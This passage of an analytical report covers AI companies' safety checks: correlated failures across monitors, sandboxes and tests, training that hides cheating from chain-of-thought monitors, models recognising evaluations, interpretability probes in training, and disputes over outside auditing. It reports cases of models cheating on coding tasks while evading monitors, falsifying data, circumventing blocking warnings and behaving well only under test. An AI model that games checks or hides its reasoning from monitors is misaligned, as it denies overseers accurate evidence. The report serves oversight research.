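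In the last row, a poor check with a different weakness helps more than a good one with the same weakness. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, recommend that researchers often prioritize safety techniques whose failures are unrelated to those of existing techniques, even if the new ones fail more often.

Checks can also fail together without a shared fault, because some cases are hard for every check. Suppose one dangerous case in ten is hard, and each of three checks misses 55 percent of the hard cases and 5 percent of the easy ones. Each check still misses 10 percent overall. But about 1.7 percent of cases will get past all three, even if the checks' mistakes within each group are unrelated.

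*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this idea to AI models that write software and models that test it. A flaw escapes when the first model makes it and the second misses it. The probability of an escape is the product of the two models' average error rates, plus the covariance between their error rates, which is positive if both tend to do badly on the same cases. To measure this tendency, Ghanem proposes dividing the tester's miss rate on the first model's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. A result of 1 means the errors are unrelated, and a higher result means the two models tend to fail together.

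A company could calculate a similar ratio for any two checks. With the 1 percent shared cause, the second check would miss about 18 percent of the dangerous cases that the first one missed, compared with 10 percent of all dangerous cases, a ratio of 1.8.

### Evidence that AI checks fail together

Separate budgets and reporting lines make it easier for staff to object, but two groups that have them can still make the same mistakes. Ghanem points out that two organisations can meet an engineering standard's requirements for technical, managerial and financial independence in verification and still license the same AI model. An outside assessor who grades transcripts with the company's own model may repeat the company's errors.

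People also make related mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults were unrelated. According to Ghanem's review, two preprints from 2026 repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found substantial shared failure. Other researchers found that AI models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. This is a problem for companies that have capable models monitor each other.

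Most of these studies concern software or models that judge other models' answers. They make it likely that AI-based checks share blind spots, but they don't give a value for c that covers a company's tests, monitors and sandboxes together. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has directly measured shared failure across models that build, defend and attack software.

Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques, including training on human feedback and having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and asked which of seven general conditions could make each one fail. They tentatively concluded that many of these conditions affect several techniques.

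One of their conditions is that a company is unable or unwilling to bear the "safety tax", the performance or money it gives up to use a safeguard. A company that is falling behind a competitor might weaken several safeguards in the same month, so the shared cause can be a management decision as well as a technical fault. However, their analysis is theoretical and leaves out safety evaluations and monitoring, which companies rely on heavily.

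On Anthropic's contractor platforms, one wrong setting disabled both a safeguard and the records that might have exposed the problem. Similarly, a model that recognises tests could distort the results of both the fixed tests and the auditor agents.

Combining checks that work differently is probably the best way to reduce shared failures. Ghanem argues that, for the faults they cover, tools that apply fixed rules don't share a learned model's blind spots. For example, a model might persuade an AI monitor to accept a bad reason for going online, but that wouldn't get it online if its machine had no network connection. Someone could still connect the machine by mistake, but that failure would have a different cause.

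### How extra checks can backfire

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the facilities less secure. He identified three ways redundancy, the use of extra components as backup, can backfire.

An extra component can create a new common-cause failure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints a passage in which Sagan considers how many engines an airliner should have. Another engine may keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it may also catch fire and destroy them. He assumes that 40 percent of engine failures do this. If each engine failed on one flight in ten, far more often than real engines do, an aircraft with one engine would crash on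 10 percent of flights. With two engines, it would crash on about 8 percent, and with three, nearly 12 percent. Boeing used a similar analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

An AI monitor that can read every transcript and halt every job could do damage if it failed or an intruder took it over. The company should therefore count the new ways to fail that the monitor adds, as well as the dangerous cases it catches.

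The second problem Sagan identifies is shirking. People, unlike spare machine parts, know about each other and may take less care if they expect a colleague to catch the mistake. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that having so many reviewers made the error easier to miss. If so, safety reviews at an AI company could fail in the same way if everyone assumes that somebody else has read a difficult appendix.

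Extra protection can also encourage people to take more risks. Sagan cites research suggesting that childproof aspirin caps increased poisonings because parents left the bottles within reach. This example is weak, since other researchers have credited such packaging with saving children's lives. His account of Challenger is more persuasive. Four senior managers at Thiokol initially supported postponing the launch, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that the joint had a second O-ring. They didn't consider that the cold would affect both rings. Executives at an AI company could make a similar mistake if they gave a poorly aligned model more access because the monitoring was good. They would be overlooking that the model's skill at hiding its intentions weakened both checks.

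Sagan showed that extra guards can do harm, but not how often they do. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, tested how much Sagan's conclusion about shirking depended on his assumption about how quickly guards become less effective as more are added. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. A third guard then adds nothing, and six guards are useless. If each additional guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness to 85 percent of what it was, the force keeps improving until it has about five guards, who are roughly 92 percent effective together. Bunn noted that no public data showed which assumption was more accurate.

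Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three problems. In the simulation, adding guards could make security worse through common-cause failure, especially when hiring outpaced the organisation's ability to supervise them. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-cause problem worse, but taking more risks did not by itself make extra guards counterproductive. The simulation was based on Sagan's ideas rather than records of real guard forces, so it can't confirm those ideas. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls.

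For AI companies, common-cause failure seems the most important of the three, because so many of their checks use similar models. Bunn suggested studying mock attacks on nuclear sites to get better evidence. He wanted people from outside the guard forces to design these exercises, since guards were unlikely to seriously consider that they might shirk. AI companies can run similar exercises with planted misbehaviour, and can repeat them much more cheaply.

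### Measures for each team

AI companies have no standard set of measures to copy. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus. The table therefore lists one suggested local measure for each team and a joint measure to read alongside it.

| Team | Local measure | How the figure can improve without more safety | Joint measure |
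|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Misbehaviour rate on fixed tests | Training on tasks that resemble the tests | Misbehaviour rate in employees' real work |
| Capability evaluation | Evaluations finished before the gate | Stopping when the model scores just below a threshold | How often later testers get more out of the model |
| Behaviour evaluation | Number of failures found | Counting many versions of one failure | Share of real incidents that a test had predicted |
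| Interpretability | Share of planted faults found | Planting faults that suit the tools | Planted faults that only this team finds |
| Monitoring | Share of planted misbehaviour caught | Planting obvious cases, or flagging nearly everything | Dangerous sessions that a person reviews in time to act |
| Security and containment | Share of escape attempts blocked | Retrying routes that the team has already closed | Escapes that the monitors also miss |
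| Misuse safeguards | Success rate of jailbreaks | Retesting old attacks, or refusing harmless requests | Share of all channels on which the safeguards are running |

Some of these joint measures can get worse while a team's own measure improves. For example, an alignment team might use training that reduces misbehaviour on its tests but also makes the model harder to monitor.

Measures of response time also depend on when timing starts. OpenAI's 30-minute target for issuing an alert runs only from when a concern is "surfaced", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. If a model misbehaves for a day before the system detects it, the monitoring team can still meet that target. The time from the model's first harmful action to the halt would be a better measure of protection, although staff can often determine it only afterwards.

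A company learns little from ordinary operation about how its checks fail together. If a sandbox blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the monitor would have caught it. To find out, someone has to run the same planted cases through every check, record each verdict separately, and count the cases that all of them miss. If all the checks miss 1 percent of cases, 300 cases would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one shared miss. But it would take roughly 5,000 cases before a change and 5,000 after it to show reliably that the rate had fallen from 1.07 to 0.57 percent. Most companies will learn more by investigating each shared miss than by tracking the rate.

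The cases should be planted by people who did not build the checks. Even then, the test will leave out any shared weakness that neither group has thought of, so the true joint miss rate is probably higher than the measured one.

If every team got a bonus for lowering the joint miss rate, each team's pay would depend on other teams' luck, and its own work would hardly change the number. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it is never best to make two people jointly responsible for the same task. A company would do better to make one person responsible for each known shared cause of misses, such as the use of a single model for all grading, and to give that person enough authority to change how several teams work. The joint miss rate is then most useful for deciding where to spend money and staff time.

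### False alarms and the cost of monitoring

A monitor can catch more misbehaviour by raising more alerts, so its catch rate means little without its false alarm rate. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A monitor catches nine of them and flags 0.1 percent of the harmless sessions, which produces about 1,009 alerts. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, a staff with 200 hours of review time a day can read them all.

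The monitoring team then makes the monitor more sensitive. It now catches 95 percent of dangerous sessions but flags 0.5 percent of harmless ones, which produces about 5,000 alerts a day. The staff can read only 1,200. If they can't tell which alerts to read first, they will see about two dangerous sessions a day instead of nine, even though the monitor catches a larger share.

OpenAI's automated investigators reduce this burden, but someone still has to review a random sample of the alerts they dismiss, or the company won't know how many real problems it is missing. This is especially important if the investigators are similar to the models they investigate.

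False alarms also take up researchers' time, so a company should count the hours of harmless work that the alarms stop. Norman warned that when security measures get in the way of work, the most dedicated employees will defeat them, like people who prop open a locked door with a wastebasket. A researcher whose job keeps stopping could ask for an exemption from monitoring, or move the job to computers that the monitors don't cover. A rising number of exemptions is an early sign that false alarms have become too disruptive.

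Monitoring also uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, and Help Net Security reports that the amount varies between kinds of training and evaluation. The estimate doesn't measure monitoring's share of the company's total computing budget or how much protection the company gets in return.

A company could consider what the computing power used for monitoring would achieve elsewhere, such as in running auditor agents or building a check that misses different cases. If the monitors and the other checks fail on the same cases, more monitoring may help less than either alternative. But the easiest way to meet a target for reducing the computing power used is to monitor less, so managers should look at that figure alongside the share of model activity that no monitor covers.

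## When training improves one measure and weakens another check

A monitor that covers every run can still stop being useful if the company trains the model on the monitor's verdicts. Suppose a model cheats on 200 of 1,000 coding tasks and usually writes in its chain of thought that it will cheat. A monitor flags 180 of the 200 attempts. The training team starts penalizing every flagged attempt, and a few weeks later the monitor raises 9 flags.

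Leaving false alarms aside, the number of flags is the number of cheats multiplied by the share that the monitor catches. If the monitor still catches 90 percent, 9 flags mean that the model now cheats on only 10 tasks. But if the model has learned to keep its intentions out of its chain of thought, and the monitor catches only 5 percent, 9 flags mean 180 cheats. Either change raises the model's score in training. Telling them apart requires a separate count of the cheating, for example from hidden tests that honest code would pass.

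Choosing between models can have the same effect more slowly. If a company repeatedly discards the versions its monitors catch, the ones it keeps may include those the monitors are bad at catching. The table shows three ways the alignment training team can improve its own results while weakening another team's checks.

| What the training uses | What the alignment training team gains | Who loses evidence | Number that would reveal the loss | Rule that protects the check |
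|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought | Fewer visible signs of cheating | Monitoring team | Share of independently confirmed cheating that the monitor catches, with its false alarm rate | Graders never see the chain of thought |
| Tests for deception | Lower deception rates on tests | Behaviour evaluation team | Deception rate when the model doesn't recognise the test | Some tests, and the method of making them, stay out of training |
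| Readings of the model's activations | Cheap scores for behaviour that is hard to grade | Interpretability team | Share of planted faults that the tools find, before and after training | Some tools stay out of training |

### Training on the chain of thought

Bowen Baker of OpenAI and his colleagues raised the first of these problems in March 2025. That July, Baker and 40 other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published a paper about it, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). The paper cites his team's work as evidence that a monitor can catch more misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought than by watching actions alone, and that training on the reasoning itself may make it a less faithful account of how the model reaches its decisions.

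Korbak and colleagues also explained why a model would write down its bad intentions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the grader scores only the final result, so training doesn't reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent. On hard tasks, a model of the usual design also needs the chain of thought as working memory, because it can do only a limited amount of reasoning before it has to write something down. On easier tasks, it may write out its reasoning only from habit, which training can remove more easily.

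In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced an extreme case. They trained a small open model to write code that passed the tests it could see while avoiding flags from a monitor that read its chain of thought, then picked a version that did this well. In 86 percent of attempts, this version cheated by writing code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The monitor flagged 1.4 percent of the cheating attempts and 2.9 percent of the others, so a flag had become slight evidence that the code was honest. Because the researchers selected this version, the result shows how bad the problem can get, but not how often it happens.

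Teams whose work has nothing to do with the monitor can also weaken it. Shorter reasoning is cheaper to run, so a company may reward brevity to save money. Anwar and colleagues rewarded brevity when training a larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B. They scored its reasoning using the method in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), which rates whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it includes everything needed to reach the answer. On difficult science questions, the average score fell modestly, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

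### Graders that saw what they shouldn't have

OpenAI built a system to detect training on chains of thought, ran it on past training runs, and found that the company had broken its own rule. AI graders for some recent models had been able to read the reasoning they were supposed to ignore. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled about 1.5 percent of the training attempts. Redwood Research, a safety research group, saw an early draft of OpenAI's report and assessed the company's evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

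OpenAI found that the graders' scores showed no easily measured difference when the graders saw the chain of thought, and that the model's monitorability score stayed fairly steady. It also repeated the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the monitorability score unaffected. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and said the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra worry the accident had caused.

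The remaining worry is that an average can miss changes in rare statements. Suppose the model mentions wanting power in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers its score only in those cases. Since 1.5 percent of all attempts were affected, that is 15 attempts in a million. Frontier training runs are so large that the model could still learn to stop mentioning it, and its monitorability score might not change at all. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed concerning statements of this kind at perhaps 3 percent.

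Anthropic has mistakenly trained against the chain of thought more than once. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the graders in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. An earlier, separate error had affected under 0.01 percent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4 seems to have been trained this way because staff were unclear about whether they wanted to avoid it. To its credit, Anthropic reported these cases itself.

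Redwood pointed out that reading 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have exposed the largest error. If 8 percent of examples contain a chain of thought, the chance that a sample of 100 includes none is about 0.02 percent (0.92¹⁰⁰). A sample that size would catch an error affecting 1.5 percent of examples about 78 percent of the time, but one affecting 0.01 percent only about 1 percent of the time. For errors that rare, Redwood suggested an automatic check that changes only the chain of thought in a transcript and tests whether the grader's score moves more than it normally does by chance.

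Redwood guessed that this happened because many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel, any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and nobody was responsible for checking all the tasks. The monitoring team would be a good choice to check them, since it has the most to lose from the mistake. It would need access to the graders' inputs and the authority to keep a faulty task out of a training run.

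Keeping the graders blind may not be enough, though. Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models don't separate their thinking sharply from their answers, so training on the answers changes the thinking too. It suspects this is the main reason they write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do.

### A better-behaved model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully. But the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later reported a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with earlier models.

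Part of the evidence comes from a test of how well a model can control its chain of thought. Testers give the model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. A low score is good, because a model that can't follow these instructions probably can't disguise its reasoning on purpose. Among chains of thought of similar length, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 16.1 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 percent.

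Astra also tends to write shorter chains of thought, some of them nearly empty, and can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. On most of OpenAI's tests, the gap with Sol narrows when Astra reasons at greater length. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. In one set of sabotage tests, where OpenAI told the model to evade detection, a sensitive monitor with access to both its actions and its reasoning missed almost nothing. OpenAI's production monitoring did worse and sometimes gave these cases too low a priority to page the security team.

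OpenAI is still looking for the cause. It is fairly confident that no significant grading of chains of thought took place, and quite confident that the model's architecture does not explain the change in control. Astra has a looped design, in which the model passes information through the same layers repeatedly, which lets it reason more before it writes anything. This design alarmed several outside experts. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), they were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

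In the same document, OpenAI reported that Astra is better aligned than Sol. It reran 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks in simulation with both models, and its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, which had become less informative. If the monitor's catch rate for Astra was less than 47 percent of its catch rate for Sol (34 ÷ 73), Astra misbehaved more often.

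A drop that large seems unlikely, and other tests support OpenAI's conclusion. For example, when a warning blocked its task, Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. OpenAI built that test after Astra's training finished, so the model can't have been trained on it. Astra probably does respect restrictions better, but the count of flags makes the size of the improvement look more certain than it is. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical post about the system card published on the forum LessWrong, goes further and treats some of the model's better-aligned behaviour as a possible warning sign.

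OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. It doesn't say what the limit is. A usable limit would be a number the company sets before the next run, such as the share of confirmed misbehaviour that a monitor has to catch at a fixed false alarm rate. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer whose model becomes less monitorable during training could go back to an earlier checkpoint. Another option is a smaller model that reasons for longer, which can match a larger model's ability while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing this takes a "monitorability tax".

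### Training against deception

A model that is rewarded for honesty in tests may become more honest, or it may get better at recognising tests and be honest only during them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of training meant to reduce scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want it to have. The method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* says the training can greatly reduce scheming but doesn't eliminate it, and that the models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicated the results.

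Apollo had the same difficulty with Astra a year later. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning identified the situation as a test in 41 percent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51 percent at the highest. Apollo, which had three days for the work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

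OpenAI checked whether recognition explained Astra's better results on the simulated coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognition in 9.6 percent of the tasks, and Sol's in 2.8 percent. If recognition had produced the improvement, excluding those tasks should have narrowed the gap between the models. But Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe flags than Sol, compared with 53 percent fewer over all the tasks. This is useful evidence, but the check excluded only the tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion.

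Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this in six open models using probes, which are simple formulas that read a concept from a model's activations. Given one test question and one message from a real user, the best probe for each model told them apart more than 70 percent of the time. But an AI judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 percent of the models' answers to 1,000 test questions. The two measures hardly agreed about which questions the models had recognised, with a correlation below 0.19 (1 would be perfect agreement).

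These models are much smaller than Astra, and the probes may have partly detected that benchmark questions are written differently from ordinary chat. But the study suggests that recognition can grow without training against deception. In the two models whose training stages the researchers could compare, fine-tuning on example answers raised the share of responses showing awareness from under 1 percent to between 3 and 4 percent.

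An experiment could give a more direct answer. Heidari and colleagues made models write more about being tested by changing their activations along the direction that the probe had found. A company could change the activations in the opposite direction, so that the model treats the test as real use, and count how often it then deceives people. If deception rises sharply, test recognition was responsible for some of the good behaviour. This would be a new use of the method, because Heidari and colleagues measured what the models wrote about tests, not whether they deceived anyone. Large changes to activations can also make a model's answers worse in general.

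Evaluators can also ask a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes this measure alongside a count of how often models bring up the subject themselves. It adds that some recognition may be unavoidable, since companies probably don't yet give models the most dangerous tasks in real life. A model given such a task has reason to suspect a test, however realistic the files are.

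To protect its tests, a company has to keep some of them, and the method of making them, away from the people who train the model. Redwood warns that if the same process produces both the training examples and the tests, the model may learn what the two have in common. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test in which a model working on a very hard hacking problem could cheat by attacking a planted service. Sol did so in 55 percent of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it had penalised cheating elsewhere but had not built training tasks aimed at that test. The test was therefore a fair check of whether the training against cheating generalised, at least for this kind of cheating.

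The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's September guidelines also recommend blocking thresholds for test recognition. If a threshold were based only on what models write, a company could easily meet it by training the model not to mention tests, even if it still recognized them. The evaluation team would then have an unreliable test and no written warning that it was unreliable. It would be safer to combine the written measure with a probe that the training team doesn't use.

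### Should interpretability tools help to train the model?

That last suggestion works only if the probe still reads the model correctly after training. Redwood argues that training against either interpretability or the chain of thought substantially reduces its value for monitoring. A model penalised for what a tool finds in its activations may learn to represent the same idea in a way the tool can't read. An auditor using the tool would then see no sign of it.

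But interpretability may help with faults that are hard to grade from a model's outputs alone. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) argued this in *Features as Rewards*, based on an experiment at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They wanted to stop Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model, from stating false facts. Checking every claim with a stronger AI model and a web search is expensive, so they trained probes to predict that checker's verdicts from activations. One pair of probes found doubtful claims. Another pair scored the model's attempts to retract or correct them, and reinforcement learning rewarded the attempts that scored well.

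The rewards cost about a ninetieth as much as the checker's verdicts. The complete system produced 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors before any corrections. The rest came from corrections made while the probes were running, including 35 points from corrections inserted into the text as the model wrote. So most of the benefit depended on keeping the probes in use after training.

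Prasad and colleagues took a precaution that other developers could copy. During training, the scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text from the model in training. The model in training therefore couldn't improve its score by changing its own activations, but it could still learn to write text that misled the probes. The researchers expected very simple probes to limit this, since a simple probe has fewer ways to learn a wrong rule than a full AI judge.

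Using a frozen copy may not work as well for deception. A frozen copy can detect that a claim is doubtful, but it can't detect what another model intended by making it. To penalise intentions, a company would probably have to read the activations of the model it is training, and the training can then change those activations. False claims are also easy to check against other sources, whereas nobody can look up a model's hidden goals. This is the best argument both for training on activations and for keeping a tool out of training to check the result.

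A reasonable compromise is to divide the tools before a run begins. The training team uses some, and the interpretability team reserves others, preferably built by different people from different data. After training, the interpretability team plants known faults in copies of the model and checks whether the reserved tools still find them. If the training tools no longer detect a fault but the reserved tools do, training has hidden the fault from one set of tools without removing it.

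Reserved tools also become less reliable with repeated use. When an audit finds a problem and the trainers retrain until the model passes, they select for models whose problems the tool misses. The interpretability team should therefore record how many times it has reported a result on each model, and build new tools before the old ones become unreliable.

### Training that keeps the check working

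Some training can make a model easier to oversee. Anwar and colleagues tried to repair their cheating model by rewarding it for reasoning that predicted its answers, without using a monitor's verdict or telling it what counted as cheating. The model writes several chains of thought and answers for the same problem. The reward for each chain compares how likely its answer is after that chain with how likely it is on average across all of them:

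reward = log (probability of the answer after its own chain ÷ average probability of that answer across all the chains)

The researchers then divide this reward by the length of the answer. Suppose there are four chains, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.275, and the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8 ÷ 0.275), or about 1.07. If the answer is equally likely after all four chains, the reasoning doesn't help predict which answer will follow, and the reward is zero. A second part of the training penalises changes in which answers follow from a given chain, which discourages the model from inventing a private code.

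This training cut the model's cheating from about 86 percent of attempts to 27 percent, and raised the share of cheating the monitor caught from 1.4 percent to 37 percent. False alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85 attempts in 100 to about 17. Without the second part of the training, the monitor caught 54.5 percent of the cheating but also flagged a fifth of the attempts that involved no cheating. The same method recovered over half of the monitorability that GPT-OSS-120B had lost on the science questions, while keeping 80 percent of the savings from its shorter reasoning.

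This is the best evidence here that behaviour and oversight can improve together, although the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. The cheating model was also small, and the researchers had deliberately damaged its reasoning. Nobody yet knows whether the method would reverse a decline like Astra's, which has no agreed cause. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its chain of thought.

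A training team that wants to use a new signal could be asked to train two copies of a model from the same checkpoint, one with the signal and one without. Someone else would count the misbehaviour in each copy by a method that doesn't rely on the monitor, then measure how much of it the monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises. They would repeat the measurements after telling both copies to evade the monitor, since a model that is easy to monitor by default can be hard to monitor when it has a reason to hide something. If the copy trained with the signal misbehaves less, and the monitor works as well on it as on the other copy both with and without the instruction to evade, the signal is probably safe to use at that scale of training.

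Sometimes the comparison will show a real gain in behaviour and a small loss of monitorability. Korbak and colleagues think a developer might reasonably accept this if supervising the model's reasoning made it dramatically better aligned. Whether the trade is acceptable depends on how much the company relies on the check it is weakening. Redwood notes that Anthropic didn't rely heavily on chains of thought in its own risk assessment, so the accidental exposures did limited damage to its safety argument. The same loss would do more damage at OpenAI, which monitors chains of thought in all of Astra's work with tools.

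## When secrecy and containment conflict with inspection

To check how well OpenAI can still monitor Astra, an outsider would need the model's chains of thought, training checkpoints, and perhaps a description of its looped design. A competitor trying to copy Astra would want much the same information.

Security staff lower the risk of theft by giving people only the access their jobs require. But evaluators often can't say in advance what they will need, because what they look at next depends on what they have just found. Outside reviewers also want to publish their findings. A private report can help a company fix a fault but doesn't inform the public.

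The fewer people who know a secret, the more each additional reader raises the risk of a leak. Suppose each person who knows it has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. If 20 employees know it, the chance of a leak that year is about 9.5 percent, and telling six outside assessors raises this to about 12.2 percent. If 500 employees know it, the chance is already about 92 percent, and telling six more people adds only about 0.2 percentage points. A company therefore has a much better reason to withhold a design known to 20 people than a document that hundreds of engineers can open.

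This calculation treats assessors like employees, but assessors can work with competing companies, as METR's staff do with Anthropic and OpenAI. AI companies worry that evaluators inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Before they joined the company, Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, and Wang was a co-author. The fullest account of what happened is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, written by Wall Street Journal reporters and published in Hindustan Times.

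Balesni had been trying to keep models' reasoning visible. That summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that let a model reason for longer without writing down its steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Balesni and some colleagues then wrote a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

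Korbak was working on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He told colleagues that METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that dealt with METR. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, a private messaging app.

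On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, published a story about Astra's design. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They called in several employees and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them.

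In an October 9 statement that Financial Express printed, OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described in their open letter. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

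The three researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him he had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels, but he wrote in a post quoted by Associated Press (2026) that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang says the company told her it fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, she had asked the IT staff to remove that access, and she reported herself at once after opening a sensitive message by mistake. The spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so the reason for Wang's dismissal is especially unclear.

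All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. In its statement, OpenAI doesn't identify the sensitive information, say who received it, or explain the further breach of trust. The researchers say they never got a written explanation.

Without those facts, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which side is right. The company may have evidence it can't publish without revealing the secret again, and it has good reason to object if staff send confidential material through an app it can't search. But if Korbak's account is complete, he lost his job over how he did work OpenAI had assigned him.

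Greenblatt's roles made a misunderstanding more likely. He was a senior researcher at one organisation and a contractor for another, and he had written a proposal on how companies should design their models. Permission to discuss the proposal with him wouldn't obviously cover the Hugging Face logs, and permission to discuss the logs wouldn't cover the design of a new model. The researchers also wrote in their letter that OpenAI was still working out its internal policies during the investigation.

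In their open letter, summarised in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the fired researchers urged OpenAI not to use the firings as a pretext for dropping its plans for outside auditors. They also thought their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They aren't neutral witnesses, but the firings would naturally cause some fear whatever the researchers did, because staff can't be sure of avoiding an offence that nobody has described to them.

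### Who approves a disclosure, how fast and in what form

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. These rules have to say who can approve disclosures. The head of research shouldn't approve them alone, since what an assessor learns may embarrass the research department, and the safety researcher who works with the assessor every day may share too much. A disclosure officer who reports to neither could handle ordinary requests and send disputed ones to a senior executive.

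The officer's decision should be in writing and name the material, the people who may receive it, and the channel. Employees could then prove what they had permission to do, and security staff could prove that someone had exceeded that permission. Such a record would probably have settled part of the argument over the Signal messages.

Quick approval matters because investigations proceed by follow-up questions. Suppose an assessor on a four-month visit asks six questions, each prompted by the answer to the last. If each approval takes five working days, the assessor spends six weeks of the visit waiting. If each takes one day, the wait is just over a week. The company could approve whole categories at the start, such as all checkpoints from one training run, so that the officer only has to consider exceptions. A request still unanswered at its deadline should go automatically to a more senior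 manager, because approving it by default would be reckless with real secrets and refusing it by default would reward the company for being slow.

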